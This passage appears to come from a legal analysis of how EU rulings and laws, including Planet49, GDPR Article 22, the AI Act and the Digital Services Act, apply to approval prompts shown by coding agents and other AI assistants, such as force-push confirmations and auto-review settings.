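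| The same prompt has a pre-ticked box that lets the vendor keep project files to improve its product | The consent rules in Planet49 |
| A recruitment agent highlights "Reject" for an applicant with a low score | Article 22 of the GDPR now, and Article 14 of the AI Act from December 2027 |
| A marketplace's assistant highlights "Accept" when it offers a business seller a paid promotion | Article 25 of the Digital Services Act |

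Planet49 doesn't cover the force-push itself, because approving a command is not usually consent to the use of data, and pressing Return is at least an action, unlike leaving a pre-ticked box alone. The rule on devices protects any information stored on them, personal or not, but allows access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. That exception probably covers an agent that reads files to do its task, but a vendor that keeps the files for its own purposes would find it much harder to rely on. Cursor's "Enable Auto-review" box is laid out much like Planet49's, but the judgment probably doesn't apply to it because the box changes how commands get approved.

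Article 22 protects people from decisions about themselves, but a force-push score rates a command, not a person. In the recruitment example, the protected person is the applicant, who never sees the prompt. The court's argument about a gap in protection relied on SCHUFA supplying its scores to separate companies, so the judgment is a less certain guide when an employer produces the score itself and would be able to explain its own system.

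Most coding agents will remain outside Article 14 even after 2027, because ordinary software development is not among the listed high-risk uses. A classifier that blocks destructive commands could make an AI system high-risk as a safety component, but only in settings such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) reproduces, also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts a water plant's controls could therefore be high-risk, while one that shows the same dialog in a web developer's editor is not.

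Two provisions already in force apply to coding agents, though neither specifies which button to highlight. Employers whose developers use agents at work must take measures to support those developers' understanding of AI, and training on careless approvals would be an obvious one. The ban on manipulative AI applies to any vendor, but only when the AI seriously distorts people's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A visible highlight on "Approve" would rarely meet that standard.
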